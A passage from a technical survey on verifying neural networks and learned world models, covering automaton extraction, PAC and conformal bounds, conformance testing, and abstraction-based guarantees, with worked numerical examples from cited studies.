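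For the experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained a recurrent network on each until it classified over 95% of its training words correctly. They then derived 138 specifications by adding accepting states to the original automata. Each original automaton therefore satisfies its specifications, and any violation is an error in what the network learned. They ran three methods on every specification, with a limit of ten minutes each:

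| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violating word | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the network | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

Random sampling proved that the network violates at least 122 of the 138 specifications. Extracting a model first and then checking it found 30 violations, so this method missed at least 92. Khmelnitsky and colleagues don't report how many of these misses were false verdicts of "satisfied" rather than timeouts, although an average running time of 444 seconds under a 600-second limit suggests many timeouts. Property-directed verification missed at least 13 violations.

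A "satisfied" verdict from either property-directed verification or random sampling guarantees, at the stated confidence, that a random word is a violation with probability below ε, but the two methods need very different sample sizes. With ε and δ both at 0.0005, the formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues give for random sampling requires about 16.6 million words. (The printed formula exchanges the two parameters, which makes no difference when they are equal.) By that formula, at most two of the 138 sampling runs can have finished, given the average number of queries. The first equivalence test within property-directed verification needs only about 16,600 words. The larger sample is enough to estimate any violation rate to within ε, whereas the smaller one only rules out rates above ε when no violation has appeared.

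The extracted automaton also revealed patterns behind individual errors. One network wrongly accepted the word abcee, and in its automaton the first four letters formed a loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found repeating errors of this kind for 81 of the 109 violations. Random sampling found more violations, but the words it found averaged 111 letters and revealed little about their cause.

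*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* presents a procedure that learns an automaton for just the set of violating words, which the network accepts but the property forbids, instead of modelling the whole network. If the learned set is empty, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound. If it is non-empty, the network certainly violates the property. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Mayr, Yovine and Visca, uses the same kind of procedure, and the learned automaton also describes the errors.

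All of these networks classify strings rather than predict an environment. To apply the methods to a world model, an engineer would have to reduce its actions to a finite alphabet and turn its predictions into a yes-or-no output, such as whether the predicted distance falls below 1 metre. The PAC bound would then apply to the world model combined with that output rule. It would cover only the first link, between the abstraction and the world model, whereas some researchers derive PAC bounds that compare latent models with the environment itself.

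### Clustered states and fidelity scores

Older extraction methods use the network's internal states as well as its outputs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes two of them. Quantisation divides the range of each number in the internal state into equal intervals, and each combination of intervals is a cell. Clustering runs the network on many inputs, records the internal states it reaches, and groups nearby states with an algorithm such as k-means. The cells or clusters become the states of an automaton. To find a transition, the program takes one network state from a cell or cluster, feeds the network a letter and records which cell or cluster the next state is in.

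A single state then determines the arrow for its whole cell, unlike in a sound abstraction. For example, if a program picks d = 1.05 from the cell [1.0, 1.5], the earlier network with d′ = 0.9 + 2 · |d − 1.25| predicts 1.3, so the program draws an arrow from the cell back to itself. But the distances between 1.2 and 1.3, a fifth of the cell, lead below 1 metre. One random pick misses them with probability 80%, and ten picks all miss them with probability 11%.

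Researchers usually judge such an automaton by its fidelity, the share of held-out runs on which it gives the same output as the network. An automaton can have high fidelity and still miss a rare output. If the network predicts a collision in one run out of 1,000, an automaton with no collision state can still have a fidelity of 99.9%, and model checking it will find no collisions.

Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses and applied k-means clustering with up to 100 clusters. The resulting automaton rejected every string. Almost no random strings are email addresses, so such an automaton would agree with a well-trained network on almost all of them.

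Quantisation gave high scores for a different reason. On networks trained on small artificial languages, Weiss and colleagues split the range of each internal number into two intervals, which gives 2⁵⁰ cells for the smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds the automata were incomplete, often had more than 60,000 states, and covered almost no words of length 1,000. Their accuracy on the words they did cover was often above 99%, but Weiss and colleagues point out that with so many cells, every network state the program visited may have had its own cell. A fidelity score on covered words should therefore be reported with the coverage.

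### Networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues developed a method that avoids choosing the cells in advance. It runs L* and compares each proposed automaton with a second, coarser abstraction of the network's internal states, which starts as a single cell. When the two disagree on a word, the program runs the network on it. If the automaton was wrong, the word becomes a counterexample for L*, so every counterexample is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. If the coarse abstraction was wrong, the program splits one of its cells. The process ends when the two abstractions agree, but they note that this doesn't prove that either agrees with the network.

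The method worked well on networks that behave like small automata. For random languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed on average with the networks on at least 99.8% of random words at every length tested up to 1,000 letters.

The method also found disagreements that random sampling missed. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with ordinary letters, and gave each extraction 400 seconds. With random sampling as the equivalence test, the extracted automata handled parentheses nested two and three deep and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training words. With the guided search, both automata handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training words. One of the last counterexamples was a word with unbalanced parentheses, which one network accepted even though it had correctly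 classified all of its training words, of which there were more than 44,000.

The email network had perfect accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

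These were small recurrent networks, and sequence models have changed a great deal since 2017, but a perfect test score can still hide errors. In the manufacturing study in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the model trained on 15% of the data scores 100% on the test set when it always outputs its most likely token. But it gives more than 9% of its probability to continuations it never outputs this way, so this test can't detect them.

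### Valid next turns and an incoherent map

A network can also predict each step well and still track its position poorly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using an environment that is a known finite automaton. They generated routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed, and a third from random walks.

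The usual tests gave excellent results. Nearly every predicted turn followed a real street, and a simple readout of the internal state gave the current intersection correctly in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues then added two tests that look at longer continuations:

- Compression takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. From there on, the network should permit the same continuations after both.
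- Distinction takes two routes that end in different situations. Some continuations are then legal after one route and not after the other, and the network should separate the same ones. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the network separates. Precision is the share of the network's separations that are true.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Correct location readout | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
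|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Disturbed shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the random-walk network. It contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the network's map.

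An invented game in the paper illustrates how misleading the one-step score can be. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since a move is illegal only when its column is full. Yet the model's distinction recall is zero. So although Vafa and colleagues prove that a network with exactly correct next steps has recovered the whole automaton, a network with almost correct next steps may have recovered none of it.

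An automaton with one state for each combination of intersection and destination is the natural abstraction of such a network, but it would represent Manhattan accurately and the network inaccurately. It merges all the routes that lead to the same state, whereas even the random-walk network treats such routes differently about half the time. A property verified on the automaton could therefore fail for the network.

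Model checking makes the problem worse, because an exhaustive search explores every permitted turn, including those a good driver would never take. Vafa and colleagues tested something similar by forcing random detours. With no detours, 99% of the routes from the shortest-path network were valid. When random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, the figure fell to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network was trained on unusual routes far more often, and 74% of its routes were still valid when detours replaced 75% of its turns.

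The compression and distinction scores have their own weakness, which is that they depend on a chosen threshold. Language models give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as permitted only if its probability was above a cutoff, 1% in this experiment. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their work with adversarial sequences and avoids such thresholds. It also warns that readouts of the internal state, like the one that located the taxi, can wrongly suggest that a network's implicit model is sound.

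Others have drawn similar conclusions for world models in robotics. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) cites the taxi result as evidence that strong next-step prediction can be a misleading sign of how a model represents state, and argues that decisions may depend more on correct states and transitions than on correct pixels. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) describes the evaluation of world models as unresolved and calls for standard, automated measures of how often a model violates the invariants of its environment.

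### When a test score becomes a bound

A fidelity score can become a statistical guarantee if the test meets certain conditions. Suppose an abstraction agrees with its network on all of n independent random runs. If the true probability of disagreement were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the engineer can rule out every p for which that probability is below 0.05, which leaves

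p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 1,000 runs produce no disagreement, the bound is about 0.3%. This is the calculation behind the PAC test, applied once to a finished abstraction. It works for any abstraction, including one built by clustering, because it depends only on the test runs.

The runs must be new, because agreement on runs that the clustering used gives no bound. They must also be independent, so successive steps of a single run don't count as separate samples. An engineer who checks ten runs of 100 steps each has ten samples, and the bound on the probability that a run contains a disagreement is 26%. This bound applies only to runs of the tested length, since a longer run has more steps at which a disagreement can occur.

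Choosing among several abstractions also weakens the bound. Weiss and colleagues note that users of clustering and quantisation generally try several settings and keep the best automaton. If an engineer tests 20 candidates on the same 1,000 runs and keeps one that had no disagreements, that result may have occurred by chance. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among the 20 candidates corrects for this and raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.6%.

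Showing that disagreements are very rare takes a very large test. To show that they occur in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer needs about three million runs without a disagreement. Like the PAC bound, the result holds only for the distribution that produced the runs.

### Replaying counterexamples

An abstraction with no bound can still help to find errors. When the model checker reports a path to a collision, the engineer can run the network on that path's sequence of actions from its initial state. If the network also predicts a collision, then the network does contain the violation, however the engineer built the abstraction. Rounding can't invalidate this result, because the replay uses the network as it runs in practice. For a network that outputs probabilities, the replay gives the probability that the network assigns to the path.

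Even a very poor abstraction can be enough to find errors in a network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks on records of who had met whom in places such as a hospital, a school and an office. Each network had to recognise chains of people along which an infection could have passed, and average accuracy on test data was 99%. Property-directed verification found a violation in every network after 0.4 seconds on average, using automata with two states. The violations were pairs of people whom the network treated as contacts although they had never met. Full extraction produced automata with an average of 124 states and took about 11 minutes per network.

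In the email experiment, Weiss and colleagues never obtained a usable automaton. The last complete one had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training words was close to random guessing. The misclassified addresses they found during extraction were still real errors by the network.

If the network doesn't predict a collision when the counterexample's actions are replayed through it, the counterexample is spurious. If the checker finds no path to a collision, there is nothing to replay, and the verdict depends on how closely the abstraction agrees with the network. A confirmed collision shows only that the network predicts one, and the real robot may stop safely on the same commands if the network underestimates how well the robot's brakes work.

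## From the network to the world: bounding prediction error

Two robots share the same world model, d′ = 0.8d + 0.4, where d is the distance to the wall in metres, and therefore the same proof of a 0.5-metre margin. One moves exactly as the network predicts. The other drives on a wet floor, where its distance follows d′ = 0.8d + 0.1. Starting from 1.5 metres, it gets closer than 1 metre to the wall on the fourth step, despite the proof.

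An engineer cannot calculate the one-step error from the network alone, so supporting premise 3 requires information about the environment. This information can be equations, measurements, or an assumption about what happens between measurements.

### Proof against known equations

If someone has written down the environment's equations, a program can prove a bound on the network's error. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this for systems that change continuously in time. Their equations have the form

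dx/dt = f(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ δ,

where x is the state and d is a disturbance that can take any value up to size δ at any moment. They train a network N to approximate f, and prove that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ

for every state x in a chosen region. They then give the network a larger disturbance:

dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

This new model includes every trajectory of the original system within the region. At any moment, the true rate of change differs from f(x) by at most δ, and f(x) differs from N(x) by at most ε − δ. So the true rate of change differs from N(x) by at most ε, which the new model allows. If no trajectory of the new model reaches a bad state, no trajectory of the original system does either. As with other sound abstractions, a violation in the new model may not occur in the original system.

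Training can't establish the bound, because it measures the error only at sample points. Abate and colleagues therefore alternate between a learner, which fits the network to the samples, and a certifier, which searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds ε − δ. The certifier uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it and others near it to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the bound holds everywhere in the region.

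Abate and colleagues use the network itself as the abstraction, to make the equations easier to verify. The network is linear on each of many small regions, so tools for piecewise-linear systems can check it. The method also handles some equations that change too abruptly for standard tools. But the systems are small, and Abate and colleagues note that the largest model in the field's annual competition has seven variables.

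An engineer can add a proven error bound to the robot's table in the same way. Suppose a solver has proved that the robot's one-step error is at most 0.05 metres for every distance from 1 to 3 metres. The engineer widens each cell's predictions by 0.05 on both sides before drawing the arrows. From [1.5, 2.0], the next distance now lies between 1.55 and 2.05, so the cell gets a second arrow, to [2.0, 2.5]. From [2.0, 2.5], the next distance lies between 1.95 and 2.45, so its arrows lead to the same two cells. A robot that starts in [1.5, 2.0] therefore never comes within 1.5 metres of the wall.

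However, the "world" in such a proof is a formula, so the method works only where someone already knows the law governing the environment. World models written as readable programs have the same limitation. Even when the law is known, the proof doesn't establish that a physical robot obeys it, so someone still has to check by measuring the robot.

### Testing a model against measurements

Engineers call this comparison conformance testing. The model usually includes disturbances of limited size, so it allows a range of behaviours, and the test is whether the system stays within that range. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, survey the possible definitions, including these two:

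- **Trace conformance:** for every sequence of inputs, each record of outputs over time (a trace) that the system can produce is also a trace of the model.
- **Reachset conformance:** for every sequence of inputs and every moment, each output that the system can have at that moment is one that the model can have at that moment.

Trace conformance is stricter than reachset conformance. Suppose a model allows two traces, one in which the robot is at 2 metres and then at 3, and one in which it is at 3 metres and then at 2. The real robot is at 2 metres both times. At each moment, one of the model's traces has the robot at 2 metres, so the robot is reachset conformant to the model. But neither trace matches the robot's whole run, so the robot isn't trace conformant.

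Under trace conformance, any property that holds on all the model's traces also holds on all the system's traces. Reachset conformance transfers fewer properties, mainly claims that the system never enters a forbidden state. In the example, it transfers "the robot never comes within a metre of the wall" to the robot, but not "the robot is at 3 metres at least once in the first two moments", which both of the model's traces satisfy and the robot violates.

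This deadline is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, but Rausch and Oehlerking use "safety" more narrowly, for a condition on the state that must hold at every moment. Their claim that reachset conformance transfers safety properties therefore doesn't cover deadlines.

If the system only stays close to the model, the engineer has to weaken the property. Suppose the outputs differ by at most ε after allowing for time shifts of up to τ. If the model's speed stays above 10 from time 1 to time 3, then the system's speed stays above 10 − ε from time 1 + τ to time 3 − τ.

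One measured trace outside the model's range refutes conformance, but traces inside the range, however many, don't establish it on their own, because the system might behave differently for inputs and states that nobody has measured. A finite set of tests can prove conformance if the system has finitely many states and the engineer knows an upper limit on their number, but a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values. Rausch and Oehlerking note that traditional software criteria would require only one test of their car model, because it has no switches between modes.

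The model describes a Volkswagen Passat that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove for UnCoVerCPS, a research project on verifying systems that combine software with physical machinery. It consists of equations of motion with error terms and contains no neural network, but the same tests would work for a network whose range of predictions a program can compute. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes four types of manoeuvre, including a lane change and a slalom, each driven five times at each of two levels of sideways acceleration. For all 40 recorded traces, a program found disturbances and measurement errors, within the same limits, that made the model reproduce the measurements.

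The model was of little use for verification, however. When Hartung and colleagues tried to compute all the states the car could reach under these limits, the sets did not converge. They suspect that a worst-case combination of sensor and actuator errors could destabilise even the real car. They then tried reachset conformance, which a model can often meet with smaller error terms. With this method they found models for only two manoeuvres, the single and double lane change at the lower acceleration. They describe the resulting sets as "noticeably conservative".

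The following year, Rausch and Oehlerking reported better results with a new algorithm. It starts with no error term, computes the states the model can reach, and checks whether any measurement falls outside them. If one does, it enlarges the error term in that direction and repeats the check. For the four manoeuvres at the lower acceleration, about 3 kilometres of driving in total, the algorithm produced one model for each manoeuvre and a general model that covers all the recorded data.

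The algorithm stops only when the model fits the measurements, so the fit is not evidence that the model will hold on the next drive. Hartung and colleagues found that some manoeuvres need larger error terms than others, especially at higher sideways acceleration. A model fitted only to gentle driving could therefore fail on a sharper turn. The engineer could enlarge the error terms as a precaution, but if they were large enough to allow every behaviour, the model would conform to any car and could not be used to prove anything about it.

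### Assumptions about what happens between tests

To bound the error at untested points as well, the engineer needs an assumption about how quickly the error can change. The usual assumption is that the error has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving a distance h from a tested point changes the error by at most L · h.

Suppose an engineer measures the robot's one-step error every 0.1 metres, from 1 to 3 metres, and finds at most 0.03. Every distance in this range is within 0.05 metres of a tested one. If L is 0.2, the error is at most 0.03 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.04 everywhere in the range, and the widened table still guarantees that the robot stays at least 1.5 metres from the wall. If L is 2, the same measurements give a bound of 0.13. The cell [1.5, 2.0] then gets an arrow to [1.0, 1.5], which reduces the guaranteed distance to 1 metre and leaves no margin.

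The measurements can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant L is too small, if the error changes too much from one tested point to the next, but not that it is large enough, because the error could still jump between tested points. The engineer can use the network's weights to compute a limit on how quickly its output changes. But the error also depends on the environment, and the environment's contribution to L has to come from physics or from the engineer's judgement. When a wheel starts to slip or a robot hits something, the motion can change so abruptly that no useful L exists.

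Rausch and Oehlerking propose a statistical version of this idea that uses a Gaussian process. After each conformance test, they record a robustness value, which is negative if the measurement falls outside the model's reachable set. For each untested manoeuvre, the Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution of robustness values, which is narrower near manoeuvres already tested. The average probability of a negative value over all manoeuvres estimates the risk that another randomly chosen test would fail. The engineer can stop testing when this estimate is low enough.

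The estimate depends on parameters that set how quickly the distribution widens with distance from the tests. Rausch and Oehlerking point out that, for a fixed set of tests, changing these parameters alone can produce any risk between 0 and 1. Software often chooses the values that best fit the data without showing them to the user. They argue that the values must be visible and must follow from physical assumptions, such as Lipschitz constants or limits on noise. In their view, political and societal agreement, and eventually technical standards, should determine which values are acceptable.

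### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that bounds the error without any such constant, but it requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use it in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* for controllers that act on camera images.

The network they call a world model only replaces the camera, as in the work by Akinwande and colleagues. It turns a state into a 96-by-96-pixel grey image, while known equations describe the motion. Their "real system" is also a simulator. It is one of three standard benchmarks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, and its rendered images stand in for real camera images. The experiment involves no physical camera or machine, so the bound covers the difference between two sources of computer-generated images.

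The method has four steps:

1. Draw k starting states at random. From each one, run the system for 20 time steps with the simulator's images, and again with the network's images.
2. For each pair of runs, record the largest deviation between their states at any step.
3. Sort the k deviations and take the one at rank (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure probability. This deviation is the bound Δ.
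4. Compute a set that contains every state the system can reach with the network's images, and widen it by Δ.

If a new run comes from the same distribution, its deviation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 deviations. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest deviation, and a new run stays within it with at least 95% probability. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives a rank above k, so the bound is infinite. Each deviation covers a whole run, so the bound includes any build-up of error over the 20 steps.

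Geng and colleagues divide the starting states of each benchmark into thousands of small cells and try to prove, for each cell, that the system will be in its goal region at step 20. The goal in CartPole is to keep a pole on a cart within 12 degrees of upright, and the goal in Pendulum is for a pendulum to end up nearly upright. MountainCar is the hill-climbing problem that Jin and colleagues also used. To check the verdicts, Geng and colleagues run the simulator from 100 starting states in each cell and count the cell as successful if every run reaches the goal.

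| Benchmark | 95% bound, older image generator | 95% bound, new network | Recall without the bound | Recall with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 0.8523 | 0.1304 |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.9641 | 0.9408 |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.9285 | 0.6458 |

The older generator takes extra random inputs that have no physical meaning. Geng and colleagues remove these inputs, and the deviations become much smaller.

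Recall is the share of positive cells that the method identifies, but the paper is inconsistent about which cells are positive. One passage treats unsafe cells as positive. But widening the reachable sets can only lead the method to label more cells unsafe, so recall for unsafe cells couldn't fall. The reported recall does fall, which makes sense only if the successful cells are positive. On that reading, the method proves success for 85% of CartPole's successful cells without the bound and 13% with it. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recall of 1 for the older generator on MountainCar and says that it labelled every cell unsuccessful, which makes sense only if the unsuccessful cells are positive.

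CartPole loses so much because its bound is large compared with its goal. The bound of 0.093 radians is about 5.3 degrees, so the predicted angle at step 20 must be within 6.7 degrees of upright instead of 12. For the pendulum, the permitted angle shrinks from 0.15 to 0.101 radians. The car in MountainCar only has to get 0.022 units further up the hill. Geng and colleagues note that CartPole strongly amplifies small errors, which makes its bound large.

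### What the bound covers

The calibration runs start from anywhere in the initial set, and each benchmark has a single bound. Geng and colleagues then use this bound for verdicts on individual cells, but the theorem doesn't give a 95% guarantee for a "proved" label on one particular cell. The theorem allows 5% of runs to exceed the bound, and these runs could all start in the same few cells. CartPole has 3,600 cells, so every run from 180 of them could exceed the bound without violating the theorem.

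A weaker claim does follow, that at most 5% of all runs start in a proved cell and miss the goal, because any such run must have exceeded the bound. If all starting states are equally likely, the guarantee could hold even if about 38% (0.05/0.13) of the runs from CartPole's proved cells failed, since at most 13% of its cells are proved. Under the same assumption, the percentage of runs from proved cells that could fail is at least 7.7% for Pendulum and 5.3% for MountainCar.

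The test runs are better evidence about a single cell. All 100 runs from each proved cell reached the goal, and if the starting states were independent random draws, this rules out a failure rate above 3% in a given cell at 95% confidence. A conformal guarantee for each cell would require calibrating each one separately, with at least 19 pairs of runs per cell, or 68,400 pairs for CartPole. That is practical in a simulator but hardly on a physical robot.

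The theorem also requires the engineer to widen the reachable set at all 20 steps. Geng and colleagues widen only the last set in their experiments, which is enough for their goals because those concern only where the system is at step 20. To show that a robot never hits a wall, they would also need to widen the sets for steps 1 to 19, which otherwise don't account for the difference between the two sources of images.

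### Coverage for one set of calibration runs

The 95% in a conformal guarantee is an average over both the new run and the calibration runs, which is called marginal coverage. If an engineer repeated the whole calibration many times, with one new run after each, at least 95% of the new runs would stay within their bounds. But in practice, an engineer calibrates once and uses the same bound for thousands of runs.

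The bound is the 95th smallest deviation among the 99 calibration runs, and by chance it may be too low. Let q be the deviation that 95% of all possible runs stay below. If at least 95 of the 99 calibration runs fall below q, the bound is also below q and covers less than 95% of future runs. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of this is about 44%. The same calculation gives a probability of about 2.5% that the bound covers less than 90% of future runs.

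Marginal coverage therefore merges the failure probability and the confidence into one number. A calibration-conditional guarantee separates them: with 95% confidence over the random draw of calibration runs, at least 95% of future runs stay within the bound. To get this guarantee from 99 runs, the engineer uses the second-largest deviation instead of the 95th smallest. With the largest deviation, 59 runs are enough, because the chance that all 59 deviations fall below the true 95th percentile, q, is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.

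Geng and colleagues' guarantee is marginal, and they don't report how many calibration runs they used, so readers can't work out how far the coverage of the published bounds might fall below 95%.

### Policies that exploit the network's errors

A conformal bound applies to runs under the policy that produced the calibration data. If the engineer then optimises a new policy inside the world model, the bound can fail even though the robot and its environment haven't changed. The optimiser selects actions with good predicted results, and these may be good actions or ones the network overestimates.

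Suppose the robot has 20 possible routes past the wall, all equally safe in reality. For each route, the network's error has a 95% chance of staying within the bound. Otherwise, the network greatly overestimates the robot's distance from the wall. If the errors on different routes are independent, the chance of at least one such overestimate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An optimiser that picks the route with the greatest predicted distance will then choose an overestimated route, so the bound fails for its choice 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a route picked at random. With 100 routes, the optimiser's failure rate is over 99%.

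Geng and colleagues' results show how closely a network's accuracy can depend on the controller. They train their network partly to produce images that lead the controller to choose the same action as the original images do. Without this part of the training, the 95% bounds rise to 0.111 for CartPole, 0.029 for MountainCar and 0.054 for Pendulum. A different controller might react to details that this training doesn't preserve, so the published bounds don't apply to it.

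*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) explains a further problem that the training data can cause. A network trained on records of a system under an existing controller also learns patterns that the controller created. For example, a data centre's operators may turn up the cooling whenever the computers are working hard. Strong cooling then coincides with high temperatures in the records, and a network could wrongly predict that turning the cooling down will lower the temperature. The predictions may be accurate as long as the operators keep to their routine, but a policy optimised inside the network would turn the cooling down when the building needs more of it.

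The remedy is to fix the policy before calibrating it on new runs, and to recalibrate after every change. Choosing among 20 policies after seeing their results needs the same correction as choosing among 20 abstractions. The correction divides the 5% failure probability equally, leaving 0.25% for each policy, so a finite bound requires at least 399 pairs of runs per policy. A bound proved for every state and action in a domain avoids this problem because it holds whichever actions the optimiser selects, as long as the system stays inside the domain.

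### Whether a learned model can have a validity certificate

Ghosh argues that there is "no accepted construction" that gives a neural dynamics model an a priori, query-conditioned validity certificate. Such a certificate would bound the error of a particular prediction, for a given state and action, before a controller acts on it. Ghosh contrasts neural models with reduced-order models, an older engineering technique that describes a complicated physical system by a few dominant patterns.

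The main example is a system for cooling a data centre. It summarised about 100 temperature readings in around ten numbers and predicted how the temperatures would respond to new cooling settings. Before each prediction, it computed an error bound from how far the query lay from the training conditions. The bound was a few percent within the range of those conditions and about 10% outside it. Operators were not to trust the system's predictions beyond a time limit of some tens of seconds.

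None of the methods above refutes Ghosh's claim. Abate and colleagues can prove an error bound in advance for every state in a region, but only if they have the equations. A Lipschitz constant gives a bound for each query, but we have to assume the constant. Conformal prediction, as Geng and colleagues use it, gives one bound for all queries, and Ghosh notes that such guarantees are weakest when a controller does something new.

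Ghosh also discusses a recent theorem about LeJEPA, a method for training networks to predict their own internal representations. Under the theorem's strict conditions, the network recovers the environment's true variables. These variables must have a Gaussian distribution and change by a fixed rule with added noise. The theorem concerns what the network represents, so it does not limit the error of any particular prediction.

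Still, the claim is weak evidence that nobody has built such a certificate. Ghosh is an independent researcher, the paper still contains placeholder references, and what counts as "accepted" is a matter of judgement. The contrast with older methods is also less sharp than it seems. The data-centre model contained constants that its builders had to measure in that building, the only place they tested it. Ghosh acknowledges that an operator who wanted the same certificate for another data centre would have had to repeat those experiments there.

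## Comparing the abstraction with the world directly

The methods so far deal with one link at a time, either from the abstraction to the network or from the network to the environment. An engineer can also skip the network by running the robot, recording which cell it is in at each step, and comparing the records with the finite model's transition probabilities. A mismatch may come from a network that mispredicts the robot or from cells that are too coarse. The comparison covers both errors, so one statistical bound can replace premises 2 and 3. The bound applies only under the conditions in which the engineer collected the data.

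### A finite model learned from a policy's runs

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) verify policies trained by reinforcement learning in environments whose equations are unknown. They run the policy and train a variational autoencoder on the recorded steps. This network learns to compress each state of the environment into a short binary code and to reconstruct the state from it. Each code is a state of the finite model, called a latent state. Codes of 9 to 16 bits give 512 to 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker.

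Training also produces a distilled policy, which is a simplified copy of the original that sees only the code, and transition probabilities between the codes. The guarantee covers the distilled policy, not the original. The encoder is a neural network, but nobody has to verify it, because it only sorts states into cells and the measurements account for however it sorts them.

The transition loss L measures how closely the finite model's transitions match the environment's. For a given state and action, the environment and the finite model each have a distribution over the next latent state. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of latent states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. L is the average of this distance over the states and actions that occur while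 the distilled policy runs in the environment.

The checked quantity is a discounted collision probability, in which a collision after t steps is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 100 steps has weight 0.37 and one after 500 steps has weight 0.007. If the discounted value is v, the ordinary probability of a collision within H steps is at most v/γᴴ, which is about 2.7v for γ = 0.99 and H = 100.

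Let G be the average gap between the discounted probability in the environment and in the finite model. After one step, the finite model may have sent some probability to the wrong latent states. This adds at most L to the average gap, since the values lie between 0 and 1. Where the finite model has the right latent state, the gap that remains is the gap at the next state. Both parts lie one step in the future, so γ multiplies each of them:

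G ≤ γL + γG, and therefore G ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

The same G appears on both sides because the average is over the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time spent in each state under that policy. If the current state has this distribution, so does the next one.

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.01, the bound is 0.99. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a finite model that is wrong by 1% per step. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.05 would require an L of about 0.0005.

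### Estimating the loss

The environment produces only one next state at each step, so an engineer can't observe the true distribution directly. Delgrange and colleagues use an upper bound on L that needs only recorded steps. At each step, they look up the probability that the finite model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and subtract it from 1. The average of these values is the estimate. It is within ε of its expected value, with confidence 1 − δ, after

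T = ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 21,911 steps. But at γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in L shifts the final bound by 0.99. To know the final bound to within 0.05, the engineer needs about 8.6 million steps.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples, but successive steps of one run are not independent. To be safe, an engineer would take steps that are far apart or from separate runs, which makes the sample even harder to collect.

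Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, including CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. For most of the trained models, the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6. The bounds that follow depend on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a collision 10 steps ahead | Bound if L = 0.2 | Bound if L = 0.6 |
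|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 19.8 | 59.4 |

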